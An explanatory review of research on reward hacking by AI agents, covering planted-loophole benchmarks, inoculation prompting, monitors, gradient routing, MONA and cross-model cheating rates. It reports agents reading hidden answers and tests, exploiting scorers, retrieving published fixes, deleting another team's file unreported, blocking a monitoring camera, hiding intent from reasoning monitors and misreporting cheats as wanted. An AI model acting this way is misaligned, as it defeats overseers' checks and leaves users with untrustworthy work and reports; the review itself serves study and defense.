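A task can also be exploitable without models exploiting it. Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing solutions (0.9 percent) by five leading models on DeepSWE were wrong. This count too is a minimum, and models made the final judgments. It still suggests that audits in which models are told to cheat greatly overstate how often cheating affects a well-built benchmark's scores.

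### Loopholes planted on purpose

Researchers can leave a loophole open to see how often agents cheat without being told to. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed planting such loopholes as trip wires. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* turns the idea into a benchmark called Hack-Verifiable TextArena, based on 21 text games. Depending on the game, the agent may find a file with the answer, a bug in the game's code, or its opponent's private instructions. The environment automatically records whether the agent uses the loophole.

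Averaged across loophole types, 12 models cheated in 17.2 percent of three-game sessions. The rate ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's behavior with one loophole did not predict its behavior with another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of the relevant sessions but opened the hidden answer in only 10 percent. In a separate experiment with ten games in a row, models that cheated once almost always cheated again.

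*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 realistic programming tasks. It added a folder named "admin" that contained the official solution and the tests, and software that logs every access to them. The table shows how often two models opened these files under different instructions.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
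| Avoid solving the task in an unintended way | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read the admin folder | 0.0% | 16.3% |

A general warning is the most realistic condition, because developers rarely know which loophole they have left open. The warning reduced the behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol but did not eliminate it, and Gemini opened the files more often. GLM-5.2 reasoned that a ban on reading the folder's contents did not prohibit running the scripts inside.

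The log reliably shows that an agent opened a file, but not why. A notice in the folder describes the files' purpose but doesn't forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Many users would not call that cheating. The log also misses any exploit that the researchers did not plant, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound.

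The method is cheap enough for regular use, since a script can add the folder to any task in the same format and the study's 2,225 runs cost about $2,500. But planted loopholes test only the agent, so a developer still needs to attack the grader to find its real weaknesses.

### Whether leaky tests teach a model to cheat

Most test suites accept some incorrect programs written in good faith. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for such programs harms it. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data.

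Zhang trained two copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 250 short Python problems. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's came from a larger set, about 105 per problem. After 400 training steps, the solve rate on new problems was only 0.20 percentage points higher for the copy trained with more tests. Zhang ruled out an advantage above 0.75 points with 95 percent confidence.

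The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the suspect programs they rewarded were wrong. But the share of such programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model had already made the same mistakes. This suggests that the tests rewarded errors the model was already making, and that the model did not learn to exploit the tests. Results were broadly similar for two other small models.

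These findings are reassuring about accidental errors in short programs, but they provide little evidence about agents that can search a project's history or edit its tests. The Qwen team saw cheating grow among such agents. A developer with limited time should probably isolate the grader and remove leaked answers before writing hundreds of extra tests for simple problems.

Zhang also found a way to decide which problems need attention that takes little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count predicted well which problems would later reward suspect programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

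### Cost, open-ended tasks and stronger agents

Hardening by hand is practical for a benchmark but not for a large training set. Repairing SWE-bench Pro took about 33 minutes per task in the original collection. The Qwen team generated about 800,000 programming tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next. At the same pace, checking them all would take roughly 440,000 hours, or more than 200 years of one engineer's working time.

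Automation is far cheaper. One of Rajan's audits of 400 rewarded runs from a public training set cost $2.51. But automated auditors and environment builders make mistakes, and they can take shortcuts too. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* says agents assigned to build training environments sometimes produced superficial checks, so the team had to filter out graders that did not work.

Many tasks also lack an answer that a program can check. For web pages, the Qwen team replaced a judge that looked at code and screenshots with one that clicks through the page in a live browser. According to *The Verification Horizon*, this stopped the model from padding its code to raise its score and led to better pages. The new judge is harder to fool because the page has to work, but a model still grades the result. A judge may have nothing to run when it grades an essay or a piece of advice.

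Even numerical answers can be difficult to grade. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked a table's length and smallest value but not the locations the task required, so it gave full credit when they were missing.

The third limit is that agents improve after the audit, as the difference between the two Claude Sonnet models showed. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues offer some hope, since they found that a weaker model's repairs greatly reduced a stronger model's success. Isolation can also fail. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working in an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. Hardening also does not remove an agent's inclination to cheat, so one unprotected environment may be enough for it to cheat again.

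### Regular loophole testing since 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues asked developers to test reward functions regularly for exploitable loopholes. This is becoming normal practice for coding benchmarks. Multi-step SWE's developers attacked their graders before release, and Terminal Bench's official repository has adopted an earlier version of the attack-and-repair system to audit its tasks.

Training environments are harder to judge because developers publish less about them. The Qwen team repeatedly searched for new tricks during training, which is close to what the 2021 paper called for. *SWE-Master* describes blocking known cheats, which is useful but does not uncover unknown ones. Two accounts are too few to show that most developers regularly test their training graders. Rajan found wrong fixes in public training sets, so at least some of their graders let errors through.

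The request has therefore been partly met, mainly where a program can check the answer. Outsiders still find many of the loopholes, as they did in SWE-bench Pro after its repair. Because an audit's result depends on the attacker as well as the tests, Rajan recommends that auditors name the attacking model and repeat the attack several times.

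## Changing the instructions, penalties and monitors used in training

SWE-bench Pro still accepted some wrong fixes after extensive repairs, so developers also look for ways to train on an imperfect grader without teaching the model to cheat. Some remedies aim to reduce cheating, while others aim to stop it from spreading to other behavior or to make it easier to detect. A remedy that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others, and the best-known one, inoculation prompting, may leave a model cheating as often as before.

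### Giving the model permission

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction requesting or permitting the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then omit that instruction when the model is in use. For example, a developer who suspects that a coding environment has loopholes can tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader there.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by training GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally picked up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals. Wichers and colleagues also introduced the method in 2025.

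Tan and colleagues think it works because less surprising examples change a model less during training. In a simple choice between two answers, the size of the update from each example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives the answer in the example. If an instruction raises p from 2 to 90 percent, 1 − p falls from 0.98 to 0.10. Training then does little to change how the model behaves without the instruction.

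To test this explanation, the researchers taught a small model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned the associations.

The instruction has to describe the behavior in the training data. When that data contained insecure code, telling the model "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and so did telling it that its code often contains subtle errors. A very similar instruction that did not mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string of characters.

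The "malicious" instruction also limited the spread of behavior learned from a dataset of reward hacking. But in all the datasets Tan and colleagues used for these tests, the inoculated models kept the narrow habit they had learned, even without the instruction.

MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models went from fooling tests to framing a colleague, also tried inoculation during reinforcement learning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that it reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and that Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from their original training text to associate cheating with other bad behavior, and that permitting the cheating breaks this link. This would also explain why the prompt's wording matters, since if the prompt forbids a cheat that the grader rewards,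 the model is also rewarded for disobeying each time it cheats successfully.

### When the misbehavior returns

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can hide misbehavior instead of preventing it. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then asked it open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The model seemed well aligned without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation), but under some system prompts, up to 31 percent of its answers were misaligned. Even harmless prompts, such as one calling the model "maximally truth-seeking", led to misaligned answers. These prompts did not have that effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code.

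In another experiment, 90 examples among about 3,000 harmless ones taught GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question requested a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the instruction was removed, seven of them gave that name in at most 1 percent of answers. In the nine models where inoculation had worked, restoring the instruction raised the average rate to nearly 100 percent. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought back the persona in a substantial share of answers.

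A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, worked better, and the persona returned only under very similar prompts. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing the wording well, but would have to test many other prompts to know whether it had worked.

These experiments trained models to imitate answers they had not written, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. To get closer to that setting, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on their own wrong answers to trivia questions and compared them with models trained on another model's wrong answers. When tested with the exact inoculation prompt used in training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 percent after training on another model's. Training on its own answers also prevented misalignment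 under similar and opposite prompts. The method helped DeepSeek-V3.1 too, but not Qwen3-32B.

Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misaligned answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4 percent of the time after training on another model's answers without reasoning, and 3.1 percent after training on answers with reasoning. The reasoning may act as a longer inoculation because it explains that the user wants a wrong answer.

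Anthropic's training had both of these advantages, which may be why its results were better. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation prompt, so the reduction of 75 to 90 percent does not measure how the models would behave if a user's request resembled that prompt. A coding request that says only passing the tests matters could be similar enough. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, so the size of this risk in deployed models is unknown.

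Other common repairs can also remove misalignment from standard tests but leave it in other settings. In Anthropic's experiment, ordinary safety training removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Diluting bad training data can mislead a developer in the same way. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers in at most 2.1 percent of standard tests, but in 31.2 percent when a system prompt asked for answers in a coding format.

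*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used inoculation prompts containing an invented word that meant a quarantined environment. Misalignment still increased whenever the test prompt contained one of these cues. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with an English synonym often increased it too, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

### Changing the prompt after the model answers

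Ordinary inoculation uses the same permissive prompt when the model writes an answer and when it learns from that answer. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* uses a different prompt for each step. The model first answers a prompt that discourages misbehavior, and is then trained as if it had given that answer to a prompt that permits misbehavior.

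The prompt that discourages cheating should produce more honest answers for training, and the model learns to give such answers even when it has permission to cheat. The paper reports less gaming, including less sycophancy, without improving the reward signal. This method therefore aims to reduce cheating itself, while inoculation mainly limits its spread.

The effect of permitting hacking in the prompt may depend on how developers collect the attempts used for training. MacDiarmid and colleagues took finished attempts, rewrote the prompts to permit hacking and trained a model to imitate the attempts. That model still became misaligned, especially when acting as an agent. Rewriting the prompts is evidently not enough if the attempts contain many cheats.

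*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* limits how much training changes the way the model interprets the prompt, without changing the prompt's wording. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this method penalizes changes in the probabilities the model assigns to each word of the prompt, not changes in its answers. On three tasks, cheating stayed below 3 percent, compared with up to 100 percent under standard training. Three tasks are too few to show that the method would work on long agentic tasks.

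### How often a monitor must catch a cheat

The most direct way to discourage cheating is to score a detected cheat as a failure. A cheat that the monitor misses still counts as a full success, so whether a model gets more reward from honest work than from cheating depends on how often the monitor catches cheats.

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability h and earns 1 if it does. Every cheating attempt passes the tests, and the monitor catches a share d of them. A caught cheat earns −L, where L = 0 means that it scores the same as an ordinary failure. Honest attempts earn more on average when

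h > (1 − d) − dL

which means that the catch rate must satisfy

d > (1 − h)/(1 + L)

| Honest success rate | Catch rate needed if a caught cheat earns 0 | Catch rate needed if a caught cheat earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 45% |
| 1% | 99% | 49.5% |

The hardest tasks need the best monitor, and models are also most likely to cheat on them. A larger penalty lowers the required catch rate, but each false alarm then takes more away from the reward for honest work. If the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of honest successes and each one receives −1 instead of +1, the average reward for an honest success falls from 1 to 0.9. The calculation of the required catch rate also ignores any difference in effort between honest work and cheating, and assumes that the catch rate stays the same throughout training.

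That last assumption is the weakest. Suppose 90 percent of a model's cheats use a trick that the monitor always catches, and the rest use one that it never catches. The monitor at first catches 90 percent of the cheats. As training removes the first trick, that share falls toward zero, while cheating disappears from the monitor's records.

Comparing attempts in groups can strengthen this effect. Suppose six of eight attempts fail without cheating and two pass by cheating. Under the formula used to train DeepSeek-R1, each cheat has an advantage of about 1.7. If the monitor catches one and scores it as a failure, the other becomes the group's only success and its advantage rises to about 2.6, so training reinforces the undetected cheat more strongly.

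Penalties can work well against known tricks, as they did for the Qwen team. But a penalty does not train the model to avoid cheats that the monitor misses, and a drop in flags does not measure how many of those cheats remain.

### Confining what a caught cheat teaches

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a monitor in another way in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in October. They let the model learn from the cheats the monitor detected, but only in a part of the network that they later removed. They call the method Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT).

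*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes training a model with two adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Developers delete one of them after training. When the monitor detects a cheat, training updates only this removable adapter, but when it misses a cheat, training updates both.

The paper suggests that missed cheats may contaminate the remaining adapter less than expected, for a reason similar to the explanation for inoculation. If learning from detected cheats also makes undetected ones likely under the complete model, a missed cheat causes only a small update to the adapter that the developers keep. This is probably only part of the explanation, because GRAFT did better than fixed inoculation adapters in one of the paper's experiments.

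Hu, Ward and colleagues found that deleting the adapter could remove even cheats that the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. This is an advantage over penalties, under which undetected cheats earn full reward and no later step removes them. But GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task than penalties did, and it sometimes failed to remove the cheating. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, and the method might work differently with a language model as the monitor.

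GRAFT aims to reduce cheating in the finished model without improving detection during training. Developers can combine it with penalties, for example by using one monitor to lower rewards and another to decide which adapter learns.

### Reading the reasoning and asking for a report

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor reading a model's written reasoning caught more cheating than one that was shown only the model's actions. The reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat on the tests even when the resulting code looks ordinary.

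Lowering a model's reward when a monitor flags its chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, can teach the model to hide its intentions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that this substantially weakens the monitor, and that developers can do it by accident. Developers therefore have to choose between using the monitor to lower rewards and keeping it as a trustworthy source of information.

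Even a monitor kept out of training can miss problems. In the o3 training run, for example, the model's reward-seeking grew without showing in its written reasoning. Anthropic found that its pre-release checks had not revealed the severe misalignment that surfaced in cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for such behavior, including a misconfigured hacking challenge that cannot be solved within the rules.

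*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* proposes leaving the original behavior visible and training the model to correct it afterward. For example, if a monitor flags 5 percent of a model's attempts, the developer would train the model to take a corrective step after each flag instead of penalizing those attempts. The developer could still use the monitor to track how often the model misbehaves. This would reduce the harm from detected cheats, but it would not reduce the number of attempted cheats or address those the monitor misses.

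In OpenAI's "confessions" work, the model gives its answer and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report for honesty without changing the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated isn't penalized for admitting it. The method is meant to improve detection, since an honest report can reveal a shortcut without making the model less likely to take one.

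o3's answers to METR's questions suggest that this approach has promise but also limits. The model identified one planned cheat as contrary to the user's intention, so it had the information needed for an honest report. On other tasks, however, it described its cheating as what the user wanted. A sincere report can still be wrong, so a developer needs an independent way to check reports before rewarding them.

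### Planning without rewards for later steps

Some cheats need several steps, none of which looks suspicious alone. For these, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed how training assigns credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later:

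ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer gives this approval without observing what the action leads to. A model can still learn long plans, but only from steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.9, but the code earns 0.6 after thorough tests and 1 after easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favors the easy tests by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA gives both sets of tests the same reward, because it does not count the code's reward when training the model to write tests.

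In the experiment, ordinary training produced easy tests and a high reward, but the code did badly on held-out tests. MONA, which used the same scores, earned less reward but produced better code.

In the second test, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary alone. Nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to use nationality without triggering the monitor, and its performance dropped sharply when only the nationality was changed. The same change had no effect on the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

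The third test was a simple grid game in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole, monitored by a camera. The episode was meant to end after one box, but the agent could block the camera and score twice. Agents trained with a long planning horizon learned this trick, while those trained with MONA did not. When the overseer was less accurate, the agent sometimes needed a somewhat longer horizon to finish the task, and in many cases the horizon could be lengthened enough without producing the trick.

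MONA's benefit depends on the overseer giving approval without considering outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model being trained learned to influence that copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA also cannot prevent cheats that take only one step, such as writing the expected test outputs into code or flattering a user in a single answer. It does not remove tendencies that a model acquired before this training, and the researchers did not test whether it limits the spread of cheating to other behavior. MONA can work when the overseer fails to recognize a cheat, but it does not improve detection.

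A model trained with MONA may not learn good plans that its overseer cannot appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts first took for a mistake. In January 2025 they judged the risks from existing systems too limited to justify this drawback and recommended better monitoring first. The break-in at Hugging Face 18 months later weakens that judgment, because agents spent many steps trying to learn about a scorer. MONA targets the training incentive for such multi-step plans, but its tests with language models involved only two steps.

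## Whether the problem grew or detection improved

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of the most serious of the many cheating cases reported in 2026. The growing number of reports could mean that models have become more likely to cheat, or only that people run more agents and watch them more closely. The evidence suggests some of both. Evaluators have found previously missed cheating in old transcripts, and some models released by mid-2026 exploited the same loopholes more than their predecessors did. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less on tests, but researchers disagree about how much to trust those results.

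### Why a count can rise without any change in the model

Four quantities multiply to give the number of reported cases:

reported cases = runs × share of runs with a loophole × chance that the model exploits it × chance that someone catches it

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share with a loophole | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the model exploits it | 5% | 5% |
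| Chance that someone catches it | 30% | 60% |
| Actual cheats | 100 | 500 |
| Reported cases | 30 | 300 |

If the number of runs grows fivefold and the share of cheats detected doubles, reports rise tenfold even though the model is exactly as likely to exploit a loophole as before. The problem has still grown for people who rely on the agents' work, because the number of cheats has risen fivefold, for example from 100 to 500.

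Dividing reports by runs removes the effect of wider use, but the reported rate still doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. To find out whether models have changed, researchers have to compare them on the same tasks and use the same method to detect cheating.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of the honest runs in the first year, it would add 99 false reports to the 30 real ones.

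### More agents at work

Raw counts of incidents are hard to interpret. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 complaints about AI agents, collected from public posts. A language model sorted them into categories and labeled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. The project describes the complaints as reports, not verified events. It rated 41 percent as causing no real damage and 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody can turn these counts into a rate without knowing how many people used agents and how many of them complained.

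Use has almost certainly grown quickly. The project's essay of the same title quotes a forecast by the consulting firm Gartner that 40 percent of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent a year earlier. That would be a more than eightfold increase in their share. However, this is only a forecast, and it doesn't measure how often each application runs its agent. It supports the view that more runs explain part of the increase in reports, but it doesn't establish how large that part is.

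The unit of counting matters too. The Hugging Face attack could enter the statistics as one incident or as hundreds of cheating runs.

### Closing a loophole for the same model

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, ran an experiment in June 2026 that separates two of the factors. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, compared scores on two benchmarks under two versions of the harness, the software that runs an agent through a benchmark. The standard version gave agents internet access and the project's history. The strict version withheld the history until scoring and blocked network access except to approved sources of software packages.

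The table shows the share of tasks each model passed on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bugs in several programming languages. Each model ran at the highest reasoning setting listed for it.

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
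| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

The gap between the standard and strict scores in each row shows how much that model gained from the loophole. Newer Claude models gained more from the same loophole. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points and the strict score by 6.0, so about 60 percent of the apparent progress disappeared when the answers were out of reach. OpenAI's models showed no such increase in the gap.

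On SWE-bench Pro, the gap was under 1 point for Opus 4.6, 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 20.7 points for Composer 2.5. Cursor no longer treats its own model's standard score on that benchmark as reliable.

Jain also had a model audit 731 runs by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which runs had passed. In 57 percent of the runs, Opus had found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it had found the fix in the project's history. Opus had retrieved the answer in 63 percent of the runs that passed.

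These figures are compatible with a gap of only 14.1 points because the gap measures how much a model gained from looking up answers, not how often it did so. Opus passed 87.1 percent of the tasks under the standard harness, so it retrieved the answer and passed on roughly 55 of every 100. Blocking access removed about 14 of those passes, which suggests that it could have solved around three quarters of the 55 without help. Opus 4.6 might also have looked up fixes for bugs it could already solve, and the gap would not show it.

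A newer model may gain more because it is more willing to search or because it is better at searching. One of Jain's cases involves both. An agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, but the installed version already included the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. The prompt also matters, since such attempts became more common when Jain's team told the model to keep working without stopping.

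This is good evidence that exploitation became more likely across three generations of Claude Opus on tasks with published answers, but much weaker evidence about tasks where there is no answer to find.

It is harder to establish whether the share of runs with a loophole is rising. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later versions from the project histories they distribute, and Cursor had been using older copies. But answers also leak through the internet, a loophole that existed before the 2026 models. *Background*, published in 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), cites tests by the company Scale AI in which models looked up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15 percent.

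### Newer models on the same tests

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR did not publish a percentage. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Sol's cheating made it impossible to say how capable the model was. METR usually measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

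| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is very wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

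The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a different result for the same model in July. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find a hidden flag within stated limits. AISI counted as cheating any attempt to reach the flag by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules, whether or not the attempt worked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model.

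| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

OpenAI's three models had 475 runs each, so the differences among them could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that training details matter as well as capability. Sol stood out in METR's tests but not in AISI's, so a model's high cheating rate on one set of tasks does not necessarily carry over to others.

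Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from the open harness in Cursor's tests. But Rogero cites a METR finding that it tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Rogero describes the evidence on capability and cheating as mixed, which fits the opposite patterns in ImpossibleBench and SpecBench.

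The widest and most recent comparison is a reward hacking test of 20 models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table shows the average share of runs with cheating for nine of the models.

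| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's broad definition covers tampering with the scorer and also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or oversteps a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

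The confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its exact rank is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, so developers probably didn't train on them directly. It sells private evaluations to AI developers but says it pays for the public ones itself.

### Successive models from the same developer

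OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show a rise followed by a fall. One measure replays real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model respond. In about 0.25 percent of coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That rate was much higher than GPT-5.5's. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results, so the category is wider than reward hacking.

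The increase reversed with the next major model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

Outside tests suggest a similar reversal for Claude, although no single test covers the whole period. The gap Cursor measured widened from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, while the rate Gray Swan measured fell from 14.1 percent for Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5. The two measures differ too much to join into one curve, but neither developer's record shows cheating rising with every more capable model. Developers seem able to reduce the behavior, at least as tests measure it, though not all equally well.

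### Company that encourages cheating

Exploitation can also become more likely without a new model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, although they rarely cheated when working alone.

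Detecting cheats did not stop them from spreading, since most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent also cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

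These results extend what Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found when they passed cheating code between agents. They also complicate any comparison over time, because if companies increasingly run agents in teams, cheating could become more common in practice while every test of a single agent shows no change.

### What evaluators find when they look again

The clearest evidence that detection has improved comes from re-examining finished runs. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how CAISI built a tool to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. The models, tasks and runs were fixed, so every case the search added to CAISI's records came from better detection.

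CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the tool gave each transcript to three language models, along with a list of known tricks and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a detection if the average was at least 5. People then checked every successful cheat that CAISI reported.

Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3 percent of transcripts on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and about the same share on SWE-bench Verified. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a server, the figure was 4.8 percent. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but instead it sent a stream of random data until the server stopped responding.

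CAISI found that several models had exploited the same few CVE-Bench tasks, so the higher rate on that benchmark is largely due to the tasks. It also found that attempts were far more common than successes. Every model tested tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench challenge, and none of the guesses worked. Some models edited SWE-bench's tests, which had no effect because the scorer restores the originals. An evaluator who counts attempts, as AISI did, will therefore report much more cheating than one who counts only successes.

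CAISI's search shows that earlier reported rates were too low, so some of the apparent increase since 2024 must come from closer inspection. It doesn't show how much, because few evaluators have scored old and new models with the same tool.

### How much the choice of monitor matters

Most large studies now use a language model to detect cheating, and the choice of model and prompt can change the reported rate severalfold. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, had a small agent match orders with delivery records. The agent's visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. Replaying each run showed what the agent had actually done.

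The table covers 58 runs, and 14 of them (24 percent) contained an attempt to cheat. The first row omits one invalid judgment.

| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Apparent cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, cheating defined by its effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 43 | 7% |
| Llama 8B, cheating defined as two specific actions | 13 of 14 | 24 of 44 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, defined by effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 44 | 17% |
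| Two fixed rules, no language model | 14 of 14 | 1 of 44 | 26% |

Changing the prompt of one small monitor raised the apparent cheating rate from 7 to 64 percent on the same runs. The stronger monitor was much better at separating cheating from honest failure, but its accuracy is uncertain because there were only 14 cheating runs.

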